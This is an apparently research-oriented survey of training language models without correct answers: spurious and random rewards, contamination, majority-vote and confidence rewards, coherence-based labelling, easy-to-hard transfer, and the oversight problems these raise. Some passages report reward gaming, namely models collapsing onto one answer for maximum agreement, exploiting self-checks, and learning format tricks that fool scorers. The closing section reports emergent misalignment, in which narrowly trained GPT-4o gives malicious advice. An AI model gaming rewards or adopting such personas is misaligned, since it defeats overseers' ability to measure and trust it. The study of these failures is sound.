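If a model saw the test problems during pretraining, a small change in its behaviour might be enough to make it produce memorised answers. *Reasoning or Memorization?* tests for memorisation by giving a model the first 60% of a problem and checking whether it can write the rest word for word. In one example with a shorter prompt, Qwen2.5-7B received only "For how many positive integers n > 1 is". It exactly completed the question, which is about when 2²⁴ is a perfect nth power, and then gave the correct answer, 7. Llama-3.1-8B continued with a different question.

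| Test set | Qwen2.5-Math-7B | Qwen2.5-7B | Llama-3.1-8B |
|---|---|---|---|
| MATH-500 | 54.6% | 21.2% | 3.8% |
| AMC | 42.2% | 33.7% | 0% |
| AIME 2024 | 20.0% | 13.3% | 0% |
| AIME 2025 | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| MinervaMath | 0.4% | 0.4% | 0% |
| LiveMathBench, May 2025 version | 0% | 0% | 0% |

The table gives the share of problems that each model completed exactly. Qwen2.5-Math-7B also answered 53.6% of the MATH-500 problems correctly after seeing only the first 60% of each, against 2.4% for Llama. On LiveMathBench, which is newer than the Qwen models, Qwen scored 2% and Llama 1%. It is very hard to answer half of a set of mathematics problems without reading the end of each, so this is strong evidence that Qwen had seen the MATH-500 test. That also fits the finding that coin-toss rewards raised scores less on the 2025 AIME questions than on those from 2024.

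To rule out memorization, the researchers generated arithmetic expressions with random numbers and operations, some of them ten steps long. Training on these with correct rewards steadily improved Qwen2.5-Math-7B. Random rewards made training unstable and gave no reliable gain, and rewarding only incorrect answers quickly destroyed the model's ability. They conclude that the gains on MATH-500 come from contamination rather than general mathematical strength.

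The second half of that conclusion is too strong, because the new problems differ from MATH-500 in other ways. Each is a single long calculation with the instructions spelled out. A model that gains on word problems by switching to a better method may have no better method available on these calculations.

Contamination also doesn't explain why the model got so many answers wrong before training if it had memorised them. Yan, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Spurious Rewards Paradox*, suggest that spurious rewards activate a pathway for retrieving the memorised answers. They examined a version of Qwen2.5-Math-7B trained with such rewards and tracked its perplexity, which is lower when a model assigns a text higher probability. As training on wrong answers continued, the model's perplexity on the MATH-500 answers fell, while its perplexity on the full text, including the questions, rose. In Llama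 and OLMo, both measures rose.

Yan and colleagues then copied internal activations from the trained model into the untrained one, layer by layer, to see which layers' activations made it produce the new correct answers. The results suggested that layers 18 to 20 trigger retrieval and that later layers adapt to the signal. When they restored the original weights in those three layers of the trained model, its accuracy on MATH-500 questions they had classed as leaked fell from 98% to 86%. The same kind of change made no difference on LiveMathBench.

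This is good evidence that a retrieval route exists, but weaker evidence that it produced most of the gain. Yan and colleagues class a question as leaked if the model got it wrong before training and right afterwards, which assumes part of what they set out to show. The untrained model also scored 78% on the leaked MATH-500 questions in the weight-restoring test, so it could apparently answer most of them under slightly different conditions. In a more selective test, they trained a detector to flag prompts that seemed to trigger retrieval, and weakened 50 neurons in layer 19 whenever it flagged one. The detector flagged 79 of 128 questions that had gone from wrong to right. Weakening the neurons made the model get 19 of the 128 wrong again. It still got the other 109 right, either because the intervention was too mild or because those answers didn't come from the retrieval route.

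MinervaMath does not fit this explanation well. Yan and colleagues treat it as contaminated because spurious rewards changed its scores dramatically, but Qwen2.5-Math-7B could complete only one of its 272 problems when given the first 60% of each. LiveMathBench scores also rose a little under spurious rewards. The model improved on the same questions whether the rewards were correct, wrong or random, which Yan and colleagues tentatively attribute to better formatting and to abilities the model already had.

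Chen and colleagues reject contamination as the explanation because a Llama model also gained, but they say that this model's base and its teacher both show signs of contamination on MATH-500. Their stronger point is that the smaller Qwen model, which they consider potentially contaminated, did not gain as much, so contamination alone is evidently not enough to explain the gains.

### Low starting scores

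Part of the gain may come from underestimating the untrained model. Chandak, Goel and Prabhu compared the starting scores in several reinforcement learning papers, including *Spurious Rewards*, with scores that other groups had measured for the same models. The papers' starting scores were often much lower, and in some cases the untrained model did better than the trained one when evaluated properly.

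*Reasoning or Memorization?* finds that much of the apparent gain from reinforcement learning came from models getting used to a chat template, the fixed set of markers that developers of assistants use to separate the user's text from the model's. Qwen's base models had not learned this format, and their accuracy on MATH-500 dropped sharply when the researchers applied it. Without the template, and with the model always choosing the most likely token, Qwen2.5-Math-7B before reinforcement learning scored about as high as the models that had gone through it.

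The program that extracts answers can have a similar effect. Mao and colleagues tested a version of OLMo-3 from the end of its main pretraining on simple word problems, where it scored 15.5%. The model often answered the question, then made up another and began to answer it, and the program could pick up a number from the second answer. When they cut off each response at the first sign of a new question, the score rose to 53%. Training that only taught the model to stop there would have raised its score by more than 37 points without improving its arithmetic.

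Oertell and colleagues attribute such gains to evaluation artefacts of this sort and to features of the algorithms. In their experiments, random rewards did not consistently improve reasoning and sometimes made it worse.

These criticisms show that a model's score may have a lot of room to improve without the model learning any mathematics, but they don't explain why random rewards would raise it. *Reasoning or Memorization?* itself replicated that rise. A low starting score also doesn't affect a comparison between two rewards used to train the same initial model, so the advantage of correct rewards over random ones is still informative.

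### The starting model

Mao and colleagues argue that the state of the model when training begins matters most. They first prove that random rewards carry no information about which answers are correct. If the same training is run twice with the same random draws but different answer keys, the model writes the same first responses in both runs, receives the same rewards, and is updated in the same way. The second step then starts from identical models, as does every later step, so both runs end with the same model. The model therefore cannot have learned anything from the answer key. The proof does not limit what the model can learn from the questions and its own responses.

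Mao and colleagues ran most of their experiments on OLMo-2-7B, whose developers released intermediate versions, or checkpoints. Its main pretraining covered 3,896 billion tokens, mostly from the web. A shorter stage called mid-training then used at most 50 billion tokens of more selective data, including material in the style of school word problems. The researchers generated 1,000 such problems from templates and held back 200 for testing. They trained each checkpoint for 500 steps per run, with correct rewards in four runs and rewards decided by a coin toss in eight.

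After 34 billion tokens, neither correct nor random rewards raised average accuracy by more than half a point. At the end of the main pretraining, when accuracy started at 2.5%, correct rewards raised it by 79.5 points and random rewards by 4.3. After the first 5 billion tokens of mid-training, when accuracy started at 13.5%, random rewards raised it by 26.8 points. Mao and colleagues call these stages dormant, receptive and autodidactic.

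The last label overstates the results. Across the twelve mid-training checkpoints, the average change under random rewards ranged from −11.8 to +26.8 points, and it exceeded 10 points at only three of them. The published scores give an average gain of a little under 4 points over all 96 runs, but more than half of the runs ended below their starting score. A few very large gains outweighed many losses, which is roughly what one would expect if random updates changed the models in widely varying ways and a few of those changes happened to work well.

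The graphs in the paper mostly show the best run at each checkpoint, which makes the pattern look more regular. The best and average runs differ most on a task that asks where invented people live, given a list of facts. The best random-reward runs reached about 80% at three of the four mid-training checkpoints tested, but the averages fell at all four, by roughly 7 to 37 points.

#### The same rollouts for two checkpoints

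To separate the effect of the model from that of its rollouts, Mao and colleagues saved rollouts from two checkpoints, one from the end of main pretraining and one from 5 billion tokens later. They trained both checkpoints on each set of rollouts with identical random rewards, and repeated this 16 times.

| Checkpoint that wrote the rollouts | Checkpoint in training | Starting accuracy | Average gain (points) |
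|---|---|---|---|
| End of main pretraining | End of main pretraining | 2.5% | +0.6 |
| End of main pretraining | Early mid-training | 13.5% | +4.5 |
| Early mid-training | End of main pretraining | 2.5% | +2.9 |
| Early mid-training | Early mid-training | 13.5% | +13.7 |

The later checkpoint gained more from either set of rollouts. The damage Chen and colleagues describe can't explain this difference, because it depends only on which rollouts are correct and which ones the coins reward, and these were the same for both checkpoints. Both checkpoints also gained more from the later checkpoint's rollouts than from the earlier one's.

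#### Prompts made of random tokens

In another experiment, Mao and colleagues changed the training prompts for the last mid-training checkpoint, which started at 20.5% accuracy. Some prompts consisted entirely of random tokens. Others kept the usual instruction to solve a mathematics problem and show the reasoning, with random tokens in place of the problem. The test always used real problems.

| Training prompt | Runs | Average final accuracy | Gained over 10 points | Ended at 5% or less |
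|---|---|---|---|---|
| Real word problems | 32 | 14.0% | 3 | 15 |
| Word problems with the words shuffled | 16 | 15.6% | 2 | 6 |
| Unrelated exam questions | 16 | 23.3% | 2 | 1 |
| Instruction and random tokens | 32 | 17.5% | 4 | 8 |
| Random tokens only | 32 | 20.4% | 0 | 0 |

With the instruction, one run rose to 68.5%, although the model never saw a real problem in training. Without it, every test of every run scored between 14.5% and 23%. The instruction made both large gains and large losses possible, but it didn't help on average, and final accuracy was lower with it. The trained parameters changed by about the same total amount in both conditions, so training without the instruction also moved the model, but apparently in directions that had little to do with solving word problems. This agrees with the covariance formula, in which the prompt helps determine where random updates take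 the model.

#### Limits of the checkpoint study

The large gains on newly generated problems show that a model can improve without having memorised the test answers. The model may still have been familiar with the type of problem, since mid-training contained similar ones and the training and test problems could share templates. Mao and colleagues accept this and regard earlier exposure to the skill as part of what they want to measure.

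The scoring also leaves doubt about what the models learned. Fifteen of the 96 random-reward runs from mid-training ended with at least 50% accuracy. Under a stricter rule, which also required the answer to appear on its own line as instructed, all 15 fell below 50%, and 11 scored zero. The models produced more correct numbers that the program could find, but some may have learned to stop at the right moment, as the OLMo-3 example suggests, without getting better at arithmetic.

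The runs with random rewards also included a small extra term that the runs with correct rewards did not. The term does not use the answers, so the proof still applies, but it may not average to zero and could have added a steady push of its own.

Mao and colleagues define reachability as the highest average score that any permitted training method could achieve from a given starting model within a fixed budget. Two checkpoints with the same score can differ greatly in reachability. OLMo-2 scored 3.5% on the word problems after both 462 billion and 839 billion tokens. Training with correct rewards then raised the earlier checkpoint to an average of 5% and the later one to 31%.

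### How the explanations fit together

Several of these explanations can apply to the same run. Random updates change the model, and clipping may steady or bias those changes. The score can then rise if the model is already close to something better, such as a memorised answer, a more accurate method or a format that the scoring program can read. The starting model and the prompt determine how close it is. The evidence does contradict the claims that gains always require clipping or always come from memorised test answers. Gupta and Joshi still regard the question as open.

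The explanations have different implications for an unseen error. If the model retrieves a memorised answer, its faulty method remains, and the error may return when the numbers in the problem change. If training only makes up for an unsuitable template, a better prompt would have done the same. Both are elicitation, though the first is hardly useful. If clipping strengthens the model's habits, the outcome depends on whether those habits are good. A model that writes three subtly wrong proofs for every right one could end up writing an even higher proportion of wrong ones.

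The checkpoint results are the most compatible with error correction. Some OLMo-2 models went from 13.5% to over 75% on new problems, and Mao and colleagues say this doesn't show that the models already had the complete ability. But they did not measure pass@k before and after training, so nobody knows how often the original models could have found the answers in repeated attempts.

Even if such runs correct errors, an overseer would struggle to benefit from them. She could train eight models with random rewards and keep the best, but she needs correct answers to find out which is best. Choosing one model out of eight conveys at most three bits of information. Mao and colleagues note that a single bit can be enough to separate an excellent model from a ruined one. Without the answers, she would have to take whichever model she happened to train, and at one of the OLMo-2 checkpoints she would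 have lost 11.8 points on average.

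## Training a model on its own votes and confidence

When a model answers the same question several times, its right answers agree with each other and its wrong ones often don't, so agreement is some evidence that an answer is right. Developers can use this agreement as a reward to train the model without knowing the correct answers.

### Majority votes as labels

Zuo, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *TTRL*, introduced the best-known method, test-time reinforcement learning. It trains a model on the test questions themselves, without their answers:

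1. The model answers a question 64 times.
2. A program extracts the final answers and takes the most common one as the label.
3. The program picks 32 of the responses for training, and gives each a reward of 1 if it matches the label and 0 otherwise.
4. GRPO updates the model.
5. The next time the question comes up, the updated model votes again.

The labels in Shao and colleagues' majority-vote experiment, by contrast, came from the untrained model and never changed. The table shows some of Zuo and colleagues' results, in per cent. GPQA is a set of graduate-level science questions.

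| Model | AIME 2024 | AMC | MATH-500 | GPQA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-Math-7B | 12.9 → 40.2 | 35.6 → 68.1 | 46.7 → 83.4 | 29.1 → 27.7 |
| Qwen2.5-32B | 7.9 → 24.0 | 32.6 → 59.3 | 55.8 → 83.2 | 33.2 → 37.7 |
| Qwen3-8B | 26.9 → 46.7 | 57.8 → 69.1 | 82.3 → 89.3 | 48.1 → 53.0 |
| Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct | 4.6 → 10.0 | 23.3 → 32.3 | 48.6 → 63.7 | 30.8 → 34.1 |

On MATH-500, Qwen2.5-Math-7B improved almost as fast as it did when Zuo and colleagues trained it on the correct answers to the same questions.

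Some of the gain probably does not come from better mathematical ability. When Zuo and colleagues trained the smaller Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B separately on each difficulty level of MATH-500, its accuracy on the easiest problems rose from 25.9% to 71.2%, and its average response shrank from 2,339 tokens to 624. Before training, it wrote more on the easiest problems than on the hardest, which suggests it was rambling, as untrained Qwen2.5-Math models often do. The Llama result is smaller but more convincing, because Llama showed few signs of having memorised MATH-500.

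### Two problems with the same starting accuracy

Suppose a model answers each of two problems correctly 40% of the time. On the first problem, no single wrong answer makes up more than 10% of its responses. On the second, 45% of its responses share one wrong answer. As with the chess moves, the vote picks the right answer on the first problem and usually the wrong one on the second.

He, Zuo and colleagues (2026), in *How Far Can Unsupervised RLVR Scale LLM Training?*, work out what happens next. If p is the share of responses that give the winning answer, one update can raise it at most to

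p × e^(1/β) / (p × e^(1/β) + 1 − p)

where β is the strength of the penalty that holds the model close to its previous version. In other words, the update multiplies the odds of the winning answer by up to e^(1/β). If each update doubles the odds and the same answer keeps winning, the shares change as follows:

| Updates | First problem: right answer | Second problem: right answer | Second problem: shared wrong answer |
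|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 40% | 40% | 45% |
| 1 | 57% | 28% | 62% |
| 2 | 73% | 17% | 77% |
| 3 | 84% | 10% | 87% |

He et al. prove that the model converges on its initial majority answer, provided that this answer remains the majority and every update increases its share. Training therefore makes the model reliable on problems where that answer is correct and entrenches the error where it is wrong.

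A larger vote does not help with the second problem. With 64 samples, the right answer wins about one vote in three by luck, but with 1,000 samples it wins only about one in 25. Wang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *On the Reliability of Majority-Vote Pseudo-Labels in Test-Time Reinforcement Learning*, separate this kind of error from ordinary sampling noise. For a question with two possible answers, let ρ be the chance that a single response is right and m the number of responses. The chance that the vote differs from the model's true majority is at most

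exp(−2m(ρ − ½)²)

With 101 responses, the bound means that the vote is wrong at most 13% of the time for a model that is right 60% of the time, and at least 87% of the time for a model that is right 40% of the time. Wang and colleagues add that one generally cannot tell the two cases apart without outside information, because a confident wrong majority looks just like a confident right one.

Zuo and colleagues are more optimistic about wrong labels. At the start of training on AIME 2024, only 37% of the voted labels were right, but 92% of the rewards were, because most wrong answers did not match the wrong label and correctly earned no reward. They call this a "lucky hit". But training can favour a wrong answer even when most rewards are correct. Suppose that 5% of responses to a question are right, 17% share the winning wrong answer, and 78% are scattered among other wrong answers. The rewards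 are correct for 78% of responses, yet right responses never earn a reward and wrong ones earn it 17/95 = 18% of the time. J is −0.18, so the update favours the wrong answer. Any improvement has to come from questions where the vote was right, or from habits that carry over from one question to another.

### Sharpening

*Self-Improvement in Language Models* (2024) named this kind of training "sharpening" and defined it as any process that shifts a model towards responses that score higher on the model's own measure of certainty. The improvement depends on "hidden knowledge", meaning that the model's certainty tracks the quality of a response, but finding the responses with the highest certainty takes a lot of computation.

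Suppose a model begins its solution with "Let" 60% of the time and with "Since" 40% of the time. After "Let" it continues in one of three equally likely ways, so each of those solutions has a probability of 20%. After "Since" it always continues in the same way, so that solution has a probability of 40%. A model that always picks the most likely next token starts with "Let" and misses its most probable solution. Someone who samples ten solutions and keeps the most common will usually find it. Sharpening trains the model to write that solution on the first attempt, which removes the need to sample and select each time.

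Training a model on its own majority vote is elicitation, since taking a vote is an ordinary sampling method. A model that used to answer 244 in most samples and 204 in some, and now always answers 244, has stopped making a mistake that nobody pointed out. The information that fixed the mistake came from its other answers.

In Zuo and colleagues' most interesting result, Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B's average single-answer accuracy on the AMC after training was more than 20 points above what the untrained model achieved by voting over 16 samples. A model that had only learned to give its initial majority answers could not have exceeded the accuracy of that vote. Zuo and colleagues explain that as the model improves, its votes become more accurate and provide better labels. This could be error correction, but the untrained model's vote was a low baseline because its responses rambled, and a better prompt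 might also have raised the vote's accuracy.

He and colleagues' experiments suggest how a model can do better than its initial vote. They trained Qwen3-1.7B-Base on 25 MATH-500 problems, one at a time, rewarding confidence instead of votes. In 22 cases, the model only became surer of the answer it already preferred, right or wrong. Two wrong answers became right and one right answer became wrong. They then trained the model separately on each of six problems where its most confident answer was mostly wrong, and tested it on two others. Both test answers changed from wrong to right. But the model had also learned to solve these two problems when trained on them directly, so they were unusually easy to fix. In another run, the model trained on 32 problems where nearly all the votes were wrong, and its scores on the AIME and AMC still rose. Like Shao and colleagues' wrong answer key, the wrong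 votes may have rewarded useful habits such as finishing a calculation.

Lin, Kuai and colleagues (2026), in *Detecting and Mitigating the Correct-Answer Extinction Window in Test-Time Reinforcement Learning*, tracked how three models did on individual problems. They report that the models could already solve 44.5% of the problems and still could afterward, newly learned to solve only 0.7%, and got worse on 21.6%. The exact numbers should be treated with caution because the results for one Llama model don't add up. Its accuracy reportedly fell by an average of 63 points on 53.8% of the MATH-500 problems and improved on almost none of the others. That should have lowered its overall score by about 34 points, but the reported score rises from 43.9% to 52.1%. The small share of newly learned problems still agrees with He and colleagues' results.

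### Confidence and entropy rewards

Voting requires final answers that a program can compare, so it is hard to apply to essays or proofs. Rewards for confidence avoid this problem because they use only the probabilities that the model assigns to its tokens. Agarwal and colleagues (2025), in *The Unreasonable Effectiveness of Entropy Minimization in LLM Reasoning*, trained models to produce low-entropy outputs, and *One-shot Entropy Minimization* (2025) credits them with the first study of this method in the later training of language models. One of their rewards for a response of T tokens is

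reward = −(1/T) × Σ H(t)

where H(t) is the entropy of the model's distribution over possible tokens at position t. If the model hesitates equally between two tokens, H is 0.69. If it gives one of them 90%, H is 0.33, so the reward is higher. Another of their rewards is the average log-probability of the tokens that the model wrote.

These rewards help when a model's confident answers are more often right than its other answers. *No Free Lunch* (2025) reports that rewards of this type matched or beat rewards for correct answers early in training, but did little for models that had already learned to follow instructions. *Maximizing Confidence Alone Improves Reasoning* (2025), however, reports strong gains for such models too. Its largest gains came from Qwen2.5-Math models that initially scored at or near zero because they struggled to follow the instructions. Those gains are weak evidence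 of better reasoning because the models may only have become better at following the instructions, as with the low starting scores in the experiments with random rewards.

The exact reward formula also matters over longer runs. If the reward is the probability of the whole response, it favours short answers. With a probability of 0.9 per token, a response of 10 tokens has a probability of 35%, and one of 100 tokens has a probability of 0.003%. In He and colleagues' experiments, the model trained with this reward began to write answers that were too brief. Averaging over tokens removes the preference for short answers but rewards adding predictable text, and the models trained that way filled their responses with repetition.

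### Labels that fit together

Votes and confidence rewards treat each question separately. *Unsupervised Elicitation of Language Models* (2025) instead looks for a set of labels that make sense together, using a method called internal coherence maximization. Each question asks whether a claim is true, for example whether answer A is better than answer B. A set of labels gets a high score if a pretrained model can predict each label from the others and the labels don't contradict each other:

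score = α × Σ log P(label | question, all other labelled questions) − number of contradictions

The constant α sets the balance between the two parts. Predictability alone would not be enough, because calling every claim true makes each label easy to predict. But that labeling contains many contradictions, since "A is better than B" and "B is better than A" cannot both be true.

For large datasets, the pretrained model first labels every question, and a program resolves the contradictions. The program then divides the questions into groups, keeping logically related ones together. For each group, it trains a copy of the model on the labels of all the other groups, uses this copy to relabel the group, and resolves any new contradictions. It then merges the new labels and repeats the process. A label that doesn't fit the pattern in the rest of the data tends to change.

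In the paper's main tests, training on these labels worked about as well as training on correct labels and better than training on labels from crowdworkers. *Self-Improvement as Coherence Optimization* (2026) offers a theoretical reason for this. The pretrained model can describe a coherent set of labels briefly, and preferring short descriptions guards against overfitting. Because pretraining supplies the knowledge of what is likely, the 2026 paper calls the whole process semi-supervised, although the search for labels is unsupervised. The advantage over crowdworkers' labels is then less surprising, since the model was trained on far more correct text than crowdworkers can draw on in a few minutes.

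The score rewards coherent labels, but labels can be coherent without being true. If half of the claims sound authoritative, a model could label those true and the rest false, and the labels would be easy to predict. Logical checks rule this out only where authoritative claims contradict each other. The method also can't discover an arbitrary preference, such as one reader's taste in poems, because the unlabelled questions contain no information about it.

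*Three Concrete Challenges and Two Hopes for the Safety of Unsupervised Elicitation* (2026) tested this weakness with datasets in which some feature other than truth stood out. All the prompting and probing methods tested did worse on them. Some also did worse when one kind of label was much more common than the other, and they were often overconfident on normative questions, which the study used as tasks that are impossible to answer correctly. Combining several predictors helped with some misleading features but did not solve the problem. The study concludes that earlier results may have been too optimistic because they came from idealised datasets. This matters most to an overseer without correct labels, because she would not notice that the method had picked up the wrong feature.

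### Agreement without accuracy

Shafayat, Tajwar and colleagues (2025), in *Can Large Reasoning Models Self-Train?*, trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B on its own votes for much longer. The model answered each problem 32 times, and the current majority answer was used as the label. On two of the three training sets, it reached about the same peak accuracy on separate tests as a model trained on correct answers. On the third and hardest set, DAPO (about 17,000 competition problems), accuracy peaked after roughly 400 to 600 steps and then collapsed. At the same point, the model's agreement with itself suddenly jumped. Its responses had turned into nearly random text followed by the same final answer to every question.

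A model that answers 7 to every question earns the maximum reward on each one, because its votes always agree.

The collapse depends on the model using the same parameters for every question. If it sharpened its answers to each question separately, it would settle on its initial majority answers and be as accurate as the initial vote. With shared parameters, learning to answer 7 regardless of the question increases agreement on all the questions at once. On hard problems, this may be easier to learn than the mathematics.

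In experiments by He and colleagues, scores rose and then fell with five different rewards based on votes or confidence. Of the many settings they tried, the most stable only delayed the collapse to about 1,000 steps. The number of training problems made a larger difference. Over 600 steps, runs with 32 or 128 problems stayed stable, while runs with 512 or more collapsed. A likely reason, which Shafayat and colleagues also suggest, is that with a small set, the model soon gives the same answer every time it tries a given problem. All its answers to that problem then get the same reward, so the model stops learning before it picks up a general habit of repeating one answer. This also helps explain why TTRL can work on small test sets.

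### Preventing collapse

Shafayat and colleagues tried three remedies on DAPO. Stopping at the peak worked well, but finding the peak required correct answers to 1% of the problems. Training only on the easiest third of the problems delayed the collapse and gave results close to training on the full set with correct answers. They could also select these easy problems by how strongly the model agreed with itself. The third remedy was to take all the labels from the untrained model's votes and keep them fixed. This stabilised training at a similar level of accuracy, because always answering 7 earns almost nothing if the labels can't change to match. *Co-rewarding* (2025) also separates the reward from the model in training, and adds labels from a second view of the data, such as a rephrased question.

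A sudden jump in agreement can warn an overseer without correct answers that training is going wrong, but agreement also rises when training goes well. Lin and colleagues instead use the flip rate as a warning sign. This is the share of problems whose majority answer changes from one step to the next. They found that on many problems the right answer wins some early votes and then disappears, and that the flip rate falls before accuracy does. Their method reduces rewards while the majority is unstable, gives a small reward to common minority answers, and skips some updates once a disputed answer has become fixed. Compared with TTRL, it raised average accuracy by 5.1 points on the Llama model and by 3.2 and 2.1 points on two Qwen models. The largest single gain, from 15.6% to 24.1% on AIME 2025, amounts to two or three of the 30 questions.

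Hwang and Hwang (2026) calculate how strongly a model must be encouraged to explore in *When Does Exploration Prevent Collapse?* In their simplest case, the reward for an answer is the chance that another sample agrees, and an extra term with strength c pushes the model towards giving all n possible answers equally often. If c is below 1/n, the model almost always collapses onto its initial favourite. If c is above n/(4(n − 1)), the model eventually gives every answer equally often. Between these limits, the result depends on where the model starts. With ten possible answers, the limits are 0.10 and 0.28.

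They also prove that exploration which treats all answers alike never changes their order, so it can keep a right answer available but can't move it past a wrong majority. In a MATH-500 experiment, a bonus for rare answers prevented collapse and raised pass@32, the chance that at least one of 32 answers is right, but single answers were less accurate than with TTRL. Wang and colleagues' method likewise targets only sampling noise. It makes smaller updates where the vote is close, and it matched or beat the strongest earlier method in 24 of 30 comparisons.

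To overturn a wrong majority, training needs information that the vote doesn't contain. *Tool Verification for Test-Time Reinforcement Learning* (2026) gets it by checking answers with external tools, so that a popular wrong answer can lose the vote. He and colleagues had models check their own work on Countdown, a puzzle about combining given numbers to reach a target. Finding a solution requires a search, but checking one takes only simple arithmetic. Training on these checks worked much better than training on confidence, and raised an instruction-tuned Qwen3-1.7B from just over 60% to more than 80%. The checks became less accurate around step 200, as the model began to exploit them, but then recovered. This remedy depends on answers being easier to check than to find.

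## How training on one behaviour changes another

Checking answers with an external tool can correct a model even when its most common answer is wrong, but an overseer may have no such tool for the work she cares about most. She may still be able to judge related work, as the proof grader can judge short proofs but not long ones. She can then train the model on the work she can judge and hope that the correction carries over to the rest, since the model uses the same parameters for both.

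### Two errors with a shared cause

Suppose three weights determine how strongly a model tends to skip steps in its proofs. One has a value of 2 and is active in every proof. The other two each have a value of 1, and one is active only in short proofs, the other only in long ones. The strength of the tendency is the sum of the active weights, which is 3 for both short and long proofs.

The grader detects skipped steps only in short proofs. Each training step lowers the two weights active there by 0.25, so the tendency to skip steps falls by 0.5 in short proofs and by 0.25 in long ones. After six training steps, the shared weight is 0.5 and the short-proof weight is −0.5, so the tendency is zero in short proofs. In long proofs it is still 0.5 + 1 = 1.5. The grader no longer detects skipped steps, so training stops while half of the undetected error in long proofs remains.

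This is generalization from correlated features. If the vector x_a lists the features active in the behaviour under training, and x_b those active in another behaviour, then a gradient step on the first gives

change in b = change in a × (x_a · x_b) / (x_a · x_a)

The dot product x_a · x_b measures how much the features of the two behaviours overlap. In the example, x_a is (1, 1, 0) and x_b is (1, 0, 1), so the ratio is ½. If the behaviours share no features, the second does not change. If the dot product is negative, correcting the first error makes the second worse. The ratio also shrinks if the model has a strong feature for recognising the situations the grader checks. If the short-proof feature had a strength of 3 instead of 1, the ratio would be 1/(1 + 9) = 0.1, and nearly all the correction would apply only to short proofs.

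The same formula holds approximately for small steps in language models, with gradients in place of features, even though the models are not linear. Bottman and Oblomkov (2026), in *Honesty Is a Race*, measured gradient overlaps in a three-billion-parameter model that had to judge whether a statement follows from given rules. Before reinforcement learning, the overlap between questions with opposite answers was 1.03 times the overlap between questions with the same answer. An update on either kind of question therefore changed the model's verdicts on both kinds by about the same amount.

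### Easy problems and hard ones

A weak supervisor labels hard problems badly. Another option is to label only the easy problems and leave the hard ones unlabelled. Hase, Bansal and colleagues (2024), in *The Unreasonable Effectiveness of Easy Training Data for Hard Tasks*, tested this on school science questions, high-school and college questions in science and mathematics, trivia, and mathematical word problems. They sorted the questions by measures such as school grade, expert rating and number of reasoning steps. They then compared how well a model did on the hard questions after seeing easy examples, hard examples or none:

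supervision gap recovered = (easy − none) / (hard − none)

If the model scores 50% with no examples, 58% with easy ones and 60% with hard ones, easy examples give 8 of the 10 points gained with hard ones, or 80%. With Llama-2-70B, this measure was usually between 70% and 100%. Unlike PGR, it subtracts the model's score on a plain prompt without examples.

Hase and colleagues needed only eight or ten solved easy problems in the prompt in one version of their experiment, and 160 training examples in others. Examples in a prompt leave the parameters unchanged, so the gains from prompting can't come from overlapping gradients. The model must already have been able to answer the hard questions, so the examples elicited an existing ability. The researchers also think that easy examples bring out existing knowledge, and they do not claim to have taught the model new skills.

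Easy examples can work better than hard ones if people make more mistakes when labelling hard problems. The researchers corrupted the labels of the high-school and college questions, with twice the error rate for the college questions. Once the error rate for high-school questions reached 10%, training on them gave better results on college questions than training on college questions did. Easy examples helped less when the difference in difficulty was larger. On college questions, training on eighth-grade science recovered 74% of the gap, and training on third-grade science recovered 57%.

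Kordi, Nayak and colleagues (2025), in *Revisiting Generalization Across Difficulty Levels*, argue that such results overestimate the transfer from easy to hard problems. They measured difficulty by how thousands of language models had done on each question, and divided each of six datasets into ten levels. They then trained seven models on one level at a time and tested them on the others. The models improved most on levels close to the one they had trained on. When the difference in difficulty was large enough, training sometimes made them less accurate.

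The two studies disagree less than they appear to. Human measures of difficulty hardly matched the model-based ones in most datasets, so many of Hase and colleagues' hard questions may have been easy for a model. But the human measures are more relevant to an overseer, who needs to know whether labels that people can supply will help on questions that people can't answer. The studies also use different baselines. On the school science questions, Kordi and colleagues found almost no gain from training on any difficulty level, so this result does not show that easy examples are worse than hard ones.

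#### Rewards on easy problems

The training method also matters. In *Easy-to-Hard Generalization* (2024), models that learned by imitating solutions transferred poorly between easy and hard problems in either direction. With reinforcement learning, training on easy problems gave much better results than training on hard problems alone. *Can Large Language Models Generalize Procedures Across Representations?* (2026) found a similar pattern when it trained models on small planning problems, with at most 14 steps and links in total, and tested them on larger ones. Every method except plain imitation improved results on the larger problems, and GRPO, a reinforcement learning method, improved them most. Transfer was harder when the same procedure appeared in a different representation, as one would expect if the change of form reduces the overlap.

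None of this shows that rewards on easy problems can teach a model to solve problems it could never solve before. Qu, Setlur and colleagues (2026) tested this more directly in *POPE*. They collected 256 problems that Qwen3-4B-Instruct almost never solved, even in many attempts, and trained the model on these together with 256 problems that it solved about 30% of the time. The model progressed faster at first than when trained on the hard problems alone, but ended up able to solve fewer of them. Adding problems that it solved about 60% of the time was worse still.

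Qu and colleagues attribute this to "ray interference", the tendency of reinforcement learning to keep improving where it already earns rewards. A hard problem whose rollouts all fail produces no update, so only the easy problems change the model. In a smaller experiment, pairing a hard problem with a closely related easy one reduced the interference, but the model still learned the hard problem more slowly than when it trained on that problem alone.

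Adding the beginning of a human solution to each hard problem worked better. With this help the model sometimes found the answer and earned a reward, and it then became better at the same problems without the help. Two versions of one problem evidently have more in common than an easy problem and a hard one. But the method requires someone who can begin a correct solution, and an overseer may not be able to.

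Rewards on easy problems can also narrow the range of problems a model can solve. *On the Primacy Bias in RLVR Training* (2026) reports that training on easy problems lowered pass@128, while training on hard problems raised it. Transfer from easy to hard problems is therefore most useful when the model has the ability but doesn't use it reliably.

### Narrow training with broad effects

Training a model on a narrow task can change its behaviour far outside that task. In 2025, Betley and colleagues trained OpenAI's GPT-4o on 6,000 programming requests with answers that contained security flaws. The model then gave malicious answers to questions unrelated to programming; for example, it suggested crimes to someone who needed money. The researchers called this *emergent misalignment*.

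In *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment*, Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues (2025) reproduced emergent misalignment at OpenAI by training models on bad advice about health, law, car maintenance and other subjects. It also occurred when they used reinforcement learning that rewarded only wrong answers. A reward is a single number, which can hardly describe a malicious character, so they suspect the model already had some representation of one.

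The researchers looked for this representation with a sparse autoencoder, a network that breaks a model's internal activations into features that are each active only occasionally. They ranked its 2.1 million features by how much more active they became after training on bad advice or insecure code, then strengthened or weakened each of the top 1,000. The feature with the greatest effect normally responds to quotations from morally questionable characters. Strengthening this "toxic persona" feature made the original GPT-4o give malicious answers, and weakening it made the misaligned models behave better. The model presumably learned to imitate many kinds of character during pretraining. Training on bad advice then makes it more likely to imitate characters who would give such advice, and those characters also behave badly in other ways.

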